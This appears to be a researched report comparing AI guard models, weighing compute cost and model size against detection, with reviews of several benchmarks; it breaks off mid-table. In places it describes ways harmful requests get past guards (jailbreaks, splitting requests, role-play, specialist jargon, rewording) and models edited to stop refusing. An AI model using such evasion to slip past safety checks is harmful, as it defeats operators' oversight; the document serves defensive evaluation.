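# Do cheaper guardrails miss more harmful or non-compliant AI outputs?

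## What guard models do, what they cost and how they are scored

A guard model is an AI model that decides whether a piece of text breaks a policy. Companies run guard models alongside chatbots, coding tools and customer-service agents, and block or reroute whatever the guard flags. Most current guards are language models that their developers have trained to classify text instead of holding a conversation. Every check takes computing power and adds delay, and a service that screens both questions and answers runs two checks per exchange. Operators therefore look for savings, mostly by choosing a smaller model or shortening the written rules that the model must process with each message. Researchers and developers disagree about whether guards still catch as many violations after these changes.

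### Where a guard sits

An input guard checks the user's message before the main model processes it, and an output guard checks the answer before the user sees it. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that the two catch different failures. (Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, produced the report in partnership with NVIDIA, which publishes its own guard models.) An input guard can stop a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, and it saves the operator the cost of running the main model on a request that won't be answered. An output guard is needed to catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Some products use only one of the two. A single guard can also score a prompt and its response in one call.

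The delay is harder to hide when the guard checks outputs. An input check can run while the main model is already working, but an output check may force the service to hold back text until the check finishes. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of this wait. The guard checks each claim as the main model writes it and stores its intermediate results for claims that have passed, so it need not process them again. Uber accepts the wait but requires 90% of guard calls to finish in under 100 milliseconds. Its guard for customer-facing agents, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), must approve every request before it reaches the agent and every answer before it reaches the customer.

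### Harmful content and an operator's own rules

A policy can be a general list of harms. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's widely copied guard, lists six: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. An output that falls under such a list is harmful wherever it appears. A policy can also be a set of rules that one operator has written for one product. An output that breaks those rules is non-compliant, even if nobody would call it harmful. Pal and colleagues give the example of a ride-booking assistant that someone persuades to give medical advice.

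A guard can be good at the first task and poor at the second. When Pal and colleagues asked a language model to sort messages using only a general description of each agent, it caught 92.6% of the adversarial messages but only 57.3% of those outside the agent's job. After they gave it a list of permitted uses and revised the wording once to address its errors, the same model caught 97.0% and 93.5%, respectively. Uber built both the guard and the test, and based the test's labels on the same list, so the gain partly measures agreement with that list. Still, the example shows how much a guard's performance can depend on rules that no general list of harms contains.

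OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* distinguishes "prebaked" guards, whose developers fixed the definition of unsafe content in training, from models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which apply whatever policy the operator supplies when the guard runs. The distinction isn't sharp, because Llama Guard also takes its list of harms as part of its input. Inan and colleagues trained it to respect changes to that list by removing categories at random from the training prompts and relabelling an example as safe if they had removed every category it violated.

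### How a guard reaches its verdict

The cheapest common design is an encoder, a model that scores a whole text without writing anything. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It processes the text in a single pass, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw on all the tokens before and after it. Three small output layers then classify whether the request is harmful, whether the response complies or refuses, and whether the response is harmful. Most encoders have a set of tasks fixed in training, but *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that takes the tasks and their labels as part of its input, so an operator can choose among the supported tasks at each call.

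Llama Guard belongs to a second type, language models that write a label. Its input contains an instruction to judge either the user or the agent, the numbered categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Because the first token gives the verdict, its probability can serve as a score. Google's ShieldGemma works similarly. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *ShieldGemma*, the software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and by default flags the text when the probability of "Yes" reaches 0.5.

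Other guards write out reasons before they give a label. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Some guards are hybrids. ThinkGuard, for example, gives its label first and can add an explanation afterwards. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared hybrids with their own guard, also called REALGUARD, which reasons in hidden states. These are strings of numbers that the model feeds back into itself without turning them into words. The table gives their measurements for guards of 8 billion parameters.

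| How the guard works | Guard | Tokens written for a verdict | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Llama Guard 3-8B | 3.1 | 29 ms |
| Label first, explanation on request | ThinkGuard-8B | 7.4 | 38 ms |
| Reasoning in hidden states | REALGUARD-8B | 14.7 | 57 ms |
| Written reasoning first | GuardReasoner-8B | 285.2 | 792 ms |

These timings come from a developer testing its rivals' models on one hardware setup, with eight inputs at a time, so the ratios between them are more reliable than the absolute times. Generating ThinkGuard's optional explanation takes another 1.45 seconds.

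Apart from encoders, most of these models need a graphics processor. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and take on the order of seconds per check on an ordinary processor.

### What a check costs

A simple rule gives the arithmetic that one check requires:

**operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed**

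*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the rule in this form. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). The tokens a guard processes are the policy, the content it judges and its own output.

A guard with 8 billion parameters needs about 2 × 8 billion × 1,000, or 1.6 × 10¹³, operations to check a 500-token message against a 500-token policy, ignoring the few tokens of the label. With a 5,000-token policy, it needs 2 × 8 billion × 5,500, or about 8.8 × 10¹³. The policy is ten times as long, but the check takes only five and a half times as many operations because the message length is unchanged. The shorter policy is realistic. *FinVault* (2026), a safety benchmark for financial agents, reports an average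 of 877 tokens per case for Llama Guard 3 and 748 for the larger Llama Guard 4, both with a standard list of harms.

Mixture-of-experts models divide part of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few of the groups for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows that the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, not the total. The Microsoft Foundry catalogue page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists that guard at 21 billion parameters in total and 3.6 billion active, and the larger version at 117 billion and 5.1 billion. The larger guard is more than five times the size of the smaller one but needs only about 1.4 times the arithmetic per token. A guard with more total parameters can also be faster. When Pal and colleagues compared candidates for Uber's guard, a model with 30 billion parameters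 and 3 billion active had a median response time of 95 milliseconds, against 170 for an 8-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token.

The operator still has to keep all 30 billion parameters in memory. When many requests run together, they use different experts, so the hardware reads more of the model than any single request needs. A mixture-of-experts guard therefore saves less money than you would expect from its number of active parameters.

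The rule also leaves out the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. This computation grows with the length of the input, but the omission is small for texts of the length that guards usually handle. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4,096 tokens, which is 1.12 times the simple estimate.

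A more serious limit is that waiting time can increase far more than the amount of arithmetic. If GuardReasoner-8B and Llama Guard 3-8B both start from 1,000 tokens of input, the 282 extra tokens that GuardReasoner writes add about 28% to the operations. But Liu and colleagues found that GuardReasoner took 27 times as long as Llama Guard. This is because a language model can process its input in parallel but must write its answer one token at a time.

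The same distinction applies to Na's estimate that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. Na's formula assumes that the reasoning guard reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. Ordinary serving software stores the results for earlier tokens, so each new token requires only its own computation. If LeanGuard and GuardReasoner-1B each take in 512 tokens and GuardReasoner writes 279 more, the average Liu and colleagues counted, the rule gives GuardReasoner about five times as much computation as LeanGuard. That gap is still large, and the gap in waiting time is probably larger, but Na's hundredfold estimate is too high.

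### Why a long policy may cost less than it seems

A policy usually stays the same from one message to the next, so a guard that processes it afresh every time repeats the same work. Prefix caching avoids this by storing the intermediate results for the start of the input, known as the key-value cache. When a new request begins with the same text, the serving software reuses those results and computes only the rest. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, from the documentation of the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, describes the technique and its main limit, which is that it shortens the time spent processing the input but not the time spent writing the output. A guard that writes long reasons therefore benefits less.

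For the 8-billion-parameter guard, caching changes the sums a good deal.

| Operations per check | 500-token policy | 5,000-token policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cached | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 8.8 × 10¹³ |
| Policy cached | 0.8 × 10¹³ | 0.8 × 10¹³ |

Without a cache, cutting the policy from 5,000 tokens to 500 saves 82% of the arithmetic. With a cache, the saving is zero under the rule but small in practice, because each token of the message must still attend to the stored policy. Under the formula in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), which includes attention, the longer policy adds roughly 7% to the arithmetic for the message in a typical model of this size (32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide). The cache also takes up memory.

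Uber's guard uses caching. Pal and colleagues report that fixed instructions and policy make up about 93% of its input tokens, and the guard replies with a single token. On one accelerator, at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds. Uber also tuned several other parts of the system, so these figures don't show the effect of caching alone.

The saving from caching depends on the order of the text. In a typical language model, the results for each token depend only on that token and those before it, so the results for a policy at the start of a prompt are the same whatever message follows. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) sets out this argument in full and explains that it fails for later text, because results computed for a passage on its own don't reflect the text now in front of it. OpenAI's guide puts the policy first and the content second, which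 suits caching. In the prompts for IBM's Granite Guardian that Artificial Analysis published, the message comes first and the judging criteria follow, so the software has to process the criteria again for every message.

Small differences near the start of a prompt can also prevent cached results from being reused. According to vLLM's design notes, the software stores results in blocks and identifies each block by its own tokens and all those before it, so changing one word makes every later block unusable. Llama Guard's prompt opens with a sentence that names either the user or the agent as the party to judge, so an operator who checks both needs two stored copies of the same list of harms. When memory runs short, vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused longest, so a rarely used policy may have to be recomputed each time.

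Encoders cannot use exact prefix caching. The results they compute for each token depend on the tokens both before and after it, so a new message changes the results for the policy too. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains this property for bidirectional models in general. It narrows encoders' compute advantage when the policy is long. An encoder of LeanGuard's size would need about 4.3 × 10¹² operations to process a 5,000-token policy and a 500-token message. The 8-billion-parameter guard with a cached policy needs about 8 × 10¹², less than twice as many, although it has twenty times the parameters.

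The two ways of saving money are thus unequal. A smaller model lowers the cost of every token that remains to be processed. A shorter policy saves much only where caching fails or the operator has not set it up. (A third approach, the cascade, has a cheap guard screen everything and pass only suspicious items to an expensive one.)

### How to score a guard

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 break the policy. It flags 90 of those and misses 10. It also flags 18 of the 900 acceptable outputs.

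| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of violating outputs that the guard flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of acceptable outputs that the guard wrongly flags | 18 / 900 = 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that truly violate the policy | 90 / 108 = 83.3% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 18 + 10) = 86.5% |
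| Threshold | Score above which the guard flags an output | The operator sets it, for example at 0.5 |

Some sources use other names for the same quantities. Artificial Analysis reports specificity, the share of safe content that a guard lets through, which is 98% here. Pal and colleagues report a false-approved rate, the share of violations that a guard misses, which is 10% here.

Most published comparisons rank guards by F1, but guards with the same F1 can miss different numbers of violations. A second guard that caught 80 of the 100 violating outputs and wrongly flagged only 5 acceptable ones would also have an F1 of 86.5%, yet it would miss 20 violations where the first misses 10. An operator who switched to it because the F1 scores were equal would double the number of violations that get through. Precision and F1 also change with prevalence, the share of all traffic that is truly violating,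 while recall and the false-positive rate do not directly depend on it.

The threshold also complicates comparisons. Lowering it makes a guard flag more content, which raises both recall and false positives, so a guard can look better at detection only because its developer set it to be stricter. Na proposes fixing the false-positive rate in advance and comparing the recall each guard reaches at that rate. This requires a usable score, but Na argues that reasoning guards tend to give scores near 0 or 1, which leaves an operator little room to adjust the threshold. A test that converts each guard's answer to "safe" or "unsafe", as Artificial Analysis's did, shows each guard at only one setting.

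Cheaper guards are therefore best compared with more expensive ones by their recall at the same false-positive rate. Suppose a guard catches 90 of 100 violating outputs and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. The operator then switches from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 1 billion, or cuts the policy from 5,000 tokens to 500, and adjusts the threshold until the false-positive rate is 2% again. If the guard now catches fewer than 90, the cheaper setup misses more violations.

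## The view that small guard models detect as well as large ones

Developers of small guard models argue that a guard only has to assign a text one of a few labels, not compose an answer or solve a problem. Na calls moderation a bounded labelling decision and cites earlier research in which written reasoning helped language models almost only with mathematics and symbolic puzzles. Fastino Labs objects in *GLiGuard* that current guards use billions of parameters for what is essentially a classification problem. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) argue that judging a response requires understanding all of it, and that encoders suit this because each token can draw on the text before and after it.

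On this view, how well a guard model detects harmful content depends more on its training examples than on its size. Once a model is large enough to recognise the usual forms of a dangerous request, extra parameters add little, but better examples still improve detection. Fastino concludes that data quality, training strategy and specialisation matter more than scale alone.

The claim is mostly about general lists of harms. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply or that combine rules, although some developers offer guards with only 4 billion parameters for custom policies. Some developers of small guards don't claim that they match large ones. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) places its separate family of compact encoders in a "practical middle tier" between narrow classifiers and large guards that write their verdicts.

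Classification is also simple only when the labels are clear. Jeon and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers had seven automated judges label about 563,000 responses as harmful or safe. The judges agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell to 0.095 for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The team then built a cleaner training set of about 307,000 responses, keeping only those that every judge labeled safe or at least five labeled harmful. A small encoder trained on that set learns from cases on which the judges mostly agreed, and a larger model may help with the contested ones.

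The final test cannot show whether small guard models detect harmful outputs as well as large ones, because its labels describe the prompts. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the test still labels the refusal harmful, and when a guard correctly allows that refusal, the test counts it as an error.

### LeanGuard: the same training data with and without reasoning

In June 2026, Na tested one part of the argument directly by training the same base model in two ways. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. Both used the same 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner, the guard that writes out its reasons before each verdict. Each example has a written chain of reasoning and labels for LeanGuard's three tasks. Na also kept the optimiser and training schedule the same, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

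| Base model | Parameters | F1 with written reasoning | F1 with label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

The scores are averages over the three tasks on public test sets. Reasoning made no measurable difference on the Llama model. It lowered T5's score by seven points, but Na gives that result less weight because T5 may make errors when it has to build on its own long text. The released GuardReasoner-1B, which uses the same Llama base and a more elaborate training recipe, reached 82.05 under Na's scoring. The full reasoning recipe therefore gained at most 0.63 points over a single round of label-only training.

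Na argues that reasoning makes little difference because the guard's verdict is usually set before it writes any reasoning. When Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for each input, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. This is limited evidence, since sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict every time. A second test is more persuasive. Na fitted a simple classifier to the guard's internal state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The classifier's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

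These results isolate the effect of reasoning, not size. The evidence on size is that LeanGuard outscores a label-only model three times as large trained on the same data. But Na acknowledges that LeanGuard also has a different architecture and newer pretraining, and claims only that a small encoder is enough to match the reasoning guards in the comparison. The largest of those guards had 3 billion parameters and scored 82.50.

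Liu and colleagues used the same nine benchmarks and included larger guards. GuardReasoner-8B scored 83.95, and the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard both scored about 84.5 in their more lenient mode. The two teams score slightly differently (Liu and colleagues put GuardReasoner-1B at 81.67), so a precise figure for the gap would be misleading. LeanGuard seems to match reasoning guards of 1 to 3 billion parameters and to score one or two points below the best guards of 4 to 8 billion.

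Na suggests that either reasoning was never necessary for moderation, or the current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to improve scores. The experiments don't show which is right, but several results suggest that the benchmarks are part of the explanation. On SimpleSafetyTests, one of the nine benchmarks, every guard in Na's main comparison scored between 99 and 100. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B using only the first 512 tokens of each text, which Na attributes to test items that are short or have the decisive content early. With a quarter of the training data, about 32,000 examples, LeanGuard reached 81.43.

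Larger models have little room to outperform smaller ones on tests like these. Size or reasoning would likely help with long conversations in which the user's purpose emerges late, but these benchmarks probably contain few such cases.

Na also compared recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of violating items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%, although their F1 scores were within about a point of each other. Guards with similar F1 scores can therefore differ widely in recall at a low false-positive rate. LeanGuard still missed more than half of the violating items, at a setting that a busy service might well choose. Na didn't run a large label-only guard at the same rate, so the gap may come from the way reasoning guards score their answers rather than from model size.

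In another experiment relevant to whether data quality decides the outcome, Na corrupted 30% of the training labels at random, and LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. Small encoders evidently tolerate a lot of careless labelling. But random errors partly cancel out over a large training set, and consistent ones would not, such as when annotators always label one kind of threat as safe.

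### GLiGuard against guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters

Fastino's GLiGuard is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. Fastino trained it on the training set released with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard, and used GPT-4.1 to add labels for 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. *GLiGuard* compares it with six larger guards on nine benchmarks, five of prompts and four of responses. The last column below averages three of the response benchmarks, leaving out SafeRLHF.

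| Guard | Parameters | F1, prompts | F1, responses | F1, responses without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
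| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

GLiGuard and WildGuard are the most informative pair to compare because they share most of their training data. They are almost equal on prompts, even though WildGuard has more than twenty times as many parameters. They also look equal on responses, but only when the SafeRLHF benchmark is included. GLiGuard scored 84.5 on it, WildGuard 64.2 and the best of the other guards 70.5. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard falls six points behind WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

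Fastino's guard leads by 14 points on one benchmark, though it is ordinary on most of the others. Part of that lead could come from differences in test items or scoring, because Fastino probably copied at least some of its rivals' scores from earlier publications. Its figures for WildGuard are identical to those Na took from the GuardReasoner paper on all eight test sets that the two tables share.

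Fastino also chose GLiGuard's decision rule using the benchmarks themselves. The guard flags a prompt if either its general safety classifier or its harm-category classifier detects harm. *GLiGuard* reports that this rule had the highest average score of the four Fastino tried, 87.7 compared with 87.0 for the safety classifier alone. The average gain is small, but the rule raised the score on SimpleSafetyTests by 4.3 points and lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, so its value to an operator depends on the prompts the guard receives.

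GLiGuard did poorly on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless requests that look harmful, scoring 74.3 against WildGuard's 94.7. Fastino's own review of errors on prompts found a similar weakness, with GLiGuard flagging the question "Like a gun?" as violence. GLiGuard also missed harmful requests inside elaborate stories and role-play. Missing these requests is the more serious error for detection, because an attacker can choose the disguise. Fastino didn't review the larger guards' mistakes, so they may fail on the same prompts.

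Some of the errors are wrong labels in the benchmarks. Fastino found that a prompt asking for a hit man was labeled "safe" and "Are you doing well today?" was labeled "unsafe". *GLiGuard* gives no rate for such mistakes, but if they are common, a gap of one or two points between guards could come from bad labels as easily as from a real difference in detection.

The time saving is easier to establish than equal detection. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds on texts of 64 tokens and 73 on texts of 1,024 tokens, while Qwen3Guard-8B took 426 and 486. Fastino ran the larger guards with a general-purpose library, so dedicated serving software would probably narrow the gap.

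### A 300-million-parameter model against a 7-billion one

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Apple researchers Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger model would be worth its cost before they committed to a small one. They fine-tuned Lite-Oute-1-300M and Mistral-7B to classify prompts, using the same training and test data from two public benchmarks. On WildGuard's benchmark, the small model had an F1 of 0.793 and the large one 0.735. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the small model scored 0.231 and the large one 0.207.

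Both models scored so low on ToxicChat that the results mainly show neither had learned the task. The training settings may also have hurt the larger model. Ilin and colleagues used the same learning rate for both, which sets how far each training step changes the model, and large models often need a lower one. The same team later used a fifth of that rate when fine-tuning another 7-billion-parameter model to generate training examples.

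The rest of the paper is better evidence that training data matters. Ilin and colleagues raised the small model's F1 on ToxicChat to 0.69 by cleaning and combining three training sets. In a separate experiment, they generated artificial examples, kept only those that resembled real ones, and reached 0.77. These gains are far larger than any difference between the two models. But the team never trained the 7-billion-parameter classifier on the improved data, which might have helped it just as much.

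The final classifier did badly on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, with an F1 of 0.615 compared with an earlier best of 0.814. Ilin and colleagues suspect that the benchmark contains kinds of harm that their training data didn't cover. The classifier's small size is probably not the reason, since the earlier score came from work on distilling guards into smaller models. If training data matters most, a small guard should work well on the harms its developers thought of, but its scores on those harms will be a poor guide to how well it detects others.

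### Fourteen guards on one test

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, testing 14 open guards, from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 prompts. All three work at Domyn, which built none of the guards. Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had the highest recall at 84.0%. Recall was 33.3% for Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, and 24.9% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion. Across the 14 guards, recall correlated weakly with the logarithm of size, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.21, p = 0.48).

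Harsh and colleagues conclude that "larger is not safer" and describe an "inverse correlation" between size and detection. But r is positive, so larger guards in their data had slightly higher recall on average. With only 14 guards, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with no relationship (p = 0.48) but also with a strong advantage for larger guards.

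The estimate also depends heavily on a few guards. Recalculating r from the published figures without MetaHateBERT, a 110-million-parameter classifier that detects only hate speech, gives about −0.13. Leaving out the two largest guards instead raises r to about 0.64.

Comparing 4 billion parameters with 20 billion is also misleading because OpenAI's guard uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. It therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as the 4-billion-parameter guard that beat it.

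### Higher recall or a stricter setting

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed violation more harmful than a false alarm. This favors any guard that flags a lot. The false-positive rates below follow from the recall and precision they report.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46% |
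| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31% |
| PoliteGuard | 110 million | 58.7% | 54% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4 billion | 46.8% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7% |

PoliteGuard, which classifies text by politeness, flagged 59% of the violating prompts and 54% of the acceptable ones, little better than flagging at random. It still ranked ninth of 14, three places above Llama Guard 4.

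Qwen3Guard's first place depends on how its "controversial" label is counted. The guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. Harsh and colleagues used strict mode and report that loose mode would cut recall to 46.75% and move the guard from first place to tenth. Strict mode also had the higher F1 in their test, but Liu and colleagues found that loose mode was better at judging requests for all three sizes of Qwen3Guard.

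Despite its fall to tenth place, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard catches far more violating prompts on this test than the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard at the same false-positive rate. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard catches 47% of them, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-safeguard, and both wrongly flag about 7% of acceptable prompts. Qwen3Guard also has higher recall than Llama Guard 4 at a lower false-positive rate. The comparison at matched false-positive rates supports the case for small guards better than the published ranking does, provided that the test measures what an operator wants a guard to catch.

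### What the prompts and policies measured

About 85% of the test items come from one of its four sources, RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text scored for toxicity by an automated tool. All 35,938 safe items come from there, so the false-positive rates reflect only one kind of text. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the test is entirely in English and covers prompts but not responses. It therefore doesn't directly measure how well the guards check outputs.

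The labels are also a problem because they depend partly on text the guards never saw. Each item in RealToxicityPrompts has a prompt and a continuation. Harsh and colleagues average the toxicity scores of the two and count the item as unsafe if the average exceeds 0.5 on any of seven scales. The guards judged only the prompts, so a mild prompt with a highly toxic continuation could count as a missed violation. Qwen3Guard kept the highest recall when the team repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, but the problem with continuations affects every cut-off.

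Toxicity also differs from what many guards look for. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 19% of harassment and 12% of profanity. Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on keywords rather than meaning. A simpler explanation is that Meta didn't train it to treat swearing as a violation. The original Llama Guard's list of harms has no entry for profanity, and Harsh's team ran Llama Guard 4 with its default settings. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* leaves several guards out of its comparison with its own small classifiers because their lists of harms differ too much.

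The results differ on prompts that people wrote to obtain harmful help. Of the 154 such prompts from StrongREJECT, Llama Guard 4 caught 92.9%, gpt-oss-safeguard 83.1% and Qwen3Guard only 54.5%. Of the 103 from HarmBench, Qwen3Guard caught all, Llama Guard 4 92.2%, gpt-oss-safeguard 80.6% and MetaHateBERT 1.9%. These samples are small and contain no safe items, but the StrongREJECT results contradict Harsh and colleagues' statement that the rankings are consistent across sources. An operator who worries about deliberate misuse should probably give these 257 prompts more weight than the 67,521 from RealToxicityPrompts.

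Harsh and colleagues did not run GuardReasoner as its developers intended, because they prompted it to answer in one word instead of writing out its reasoning. Their main comparison lists DynaGuard at 8 billion parameters, but their set-up notes name the 4-billion version. If they used the smaller version, the correlation would fall slightly, to about 0.19.

The policy matters most for gpt-oss-safeguard, because that guard applies whatever rules it receives. Harsh and colleagues state that it used "NIST category-specific policy prompts", based on the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They divided the framework's safety heading into eight categories themselves. They don't print the prompts or explain whether the guard checked each item against all eight policies or only one, or what reasoning effort they set. A narrow definition of a threat would lower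 recall even for a capable guard, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 11% of the items in that category. Its overall recall of 24.9% could come from a weak guard, from policies that left out much of what the toxicity tool counts, or from both.

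## The view that cutting model size costs detection

Other researchers and developers argue that small guard models recognise ordinary harmful requests but are more likely than larger ones to miss violations that are harder to spot. A small model can learn to recognise the wording of a plain request for bomb-making instructions. It is harder to catch a harmful passage late in a long answer, an indirect request, text in a language with few training examples, or text reworded to get past the guard. Judging such cases takes broader knowledge and an ability to connect distant parts of a text, and larger models are generally better at both. Wang and Li (2025) report in *OpenGuardrails* that guards of up to 4 billion parameters struggled with ambiguous and reworded text, while guards of 10 billion or more understood context better and gave more reliable confidence scores.

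If most test items are easy, a small guard's average score will be close to a large one's even when it misses many more of the hard cases. If the argument is right, small and large guards should therefore differ little in average score but a lot on particular slices, the parts of a test that researchers score separately. LeanGuard's good averages are compatible with this. It would be evidence against the argument if the smallest guard in a family scored about as well as the larger ones on the hard slices too.

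### Losses that an average hides

Alibaba's own results for Qwen3Guard fit the prediction. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for three sizes of the guard. The last three rows show results on RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts in many languages.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts, average of seven benchmarks | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English responses, average of seven benchmarks | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
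| RTP-LX, English | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| RTP-LX, Arabic | 75.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| RTP-LX, average of 30 less common languages | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The RTP-LX scores are for strict mode. The two averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, which flatters all three sizes.

In English, the smallest guard's F1 is 98% of the largest one's on all three measures, a loss of 2 points. In the 30 less common languages, it is 86%, a loss of almost 12 points. Chinese and English make up nearly half of Qwen3Guard's training examples, while languages outside the 13 most common make up less than 6%. For a rare language, the guard probably relies on what its base model learned in general pretraining, and a larger base model learned more.

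In the same report, increasing Google's ShieldGemma from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised its F1 on the English part of RTP-LX only from 75.8 to 76.1, but raised it from 51.6 to 58.2 in the 30 less common languages. A larger model doesn't always do better in other languages. On a multilingual test of responses, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 78.1 and the 8-billion version 77.6.

An average can also depend on how many items each benchmark contains. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard for text and images that outputs only a label. Its average F1 on responses was 77.31, against 76.56 for a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning. The average counts every item equally, and two benchmarks on which ResponseGuard led contain about two thirds of the text responses. The reasoning guards narrowly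 led on three smaller benchmarks. The gaps are too small to matter much, but weighting each benchmark equally might have reversed the ranking.

Evidence on indirect requests is less favorable to the view that detection depends on size. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful requests phrased in the technical language of finance, medicine and law. One asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misrepresentation, but the wording doesn't look dangerous to a reader who doesn't know the term.

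Choi and colleagues compared WildGuard and ExpGuard, which both have 7 billion parameters. On the prompts in their test, WildGuard had an F1 of 84.4, while ExpGuard scored 93.3 after training that included about 20,000 specialist examples. Without those examples, ExpGuard scored 85.3, so specialist training made a large difference with no change in size. The comparison favors ExpGuard because the team made ExpGuard's training data and the test in much the same way. The result also doesn't show that a much smaller guard could learn the same material equally well.

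### TRACE: the same guards in different sizes

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful independent comparison of guard sizes. The researchers work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, neither of which developed any of the guards. Their benchmark, also called TRACE, has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from an existing safety benchmark and cover nine kinds of risk, and the safe prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.

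The team gave each prompt to four reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before a final answer. Two of the models had their normal safety training, and two had been edited to stop them refusing. A trace can contain dangerous instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. After discarding incomplete outputs, the team had 5,000 sets of a prompt, a trace and an answer, and it used 18 guards to judge each part. The table gives F1 scores for the five guard families that came in more than one size.

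| Family | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
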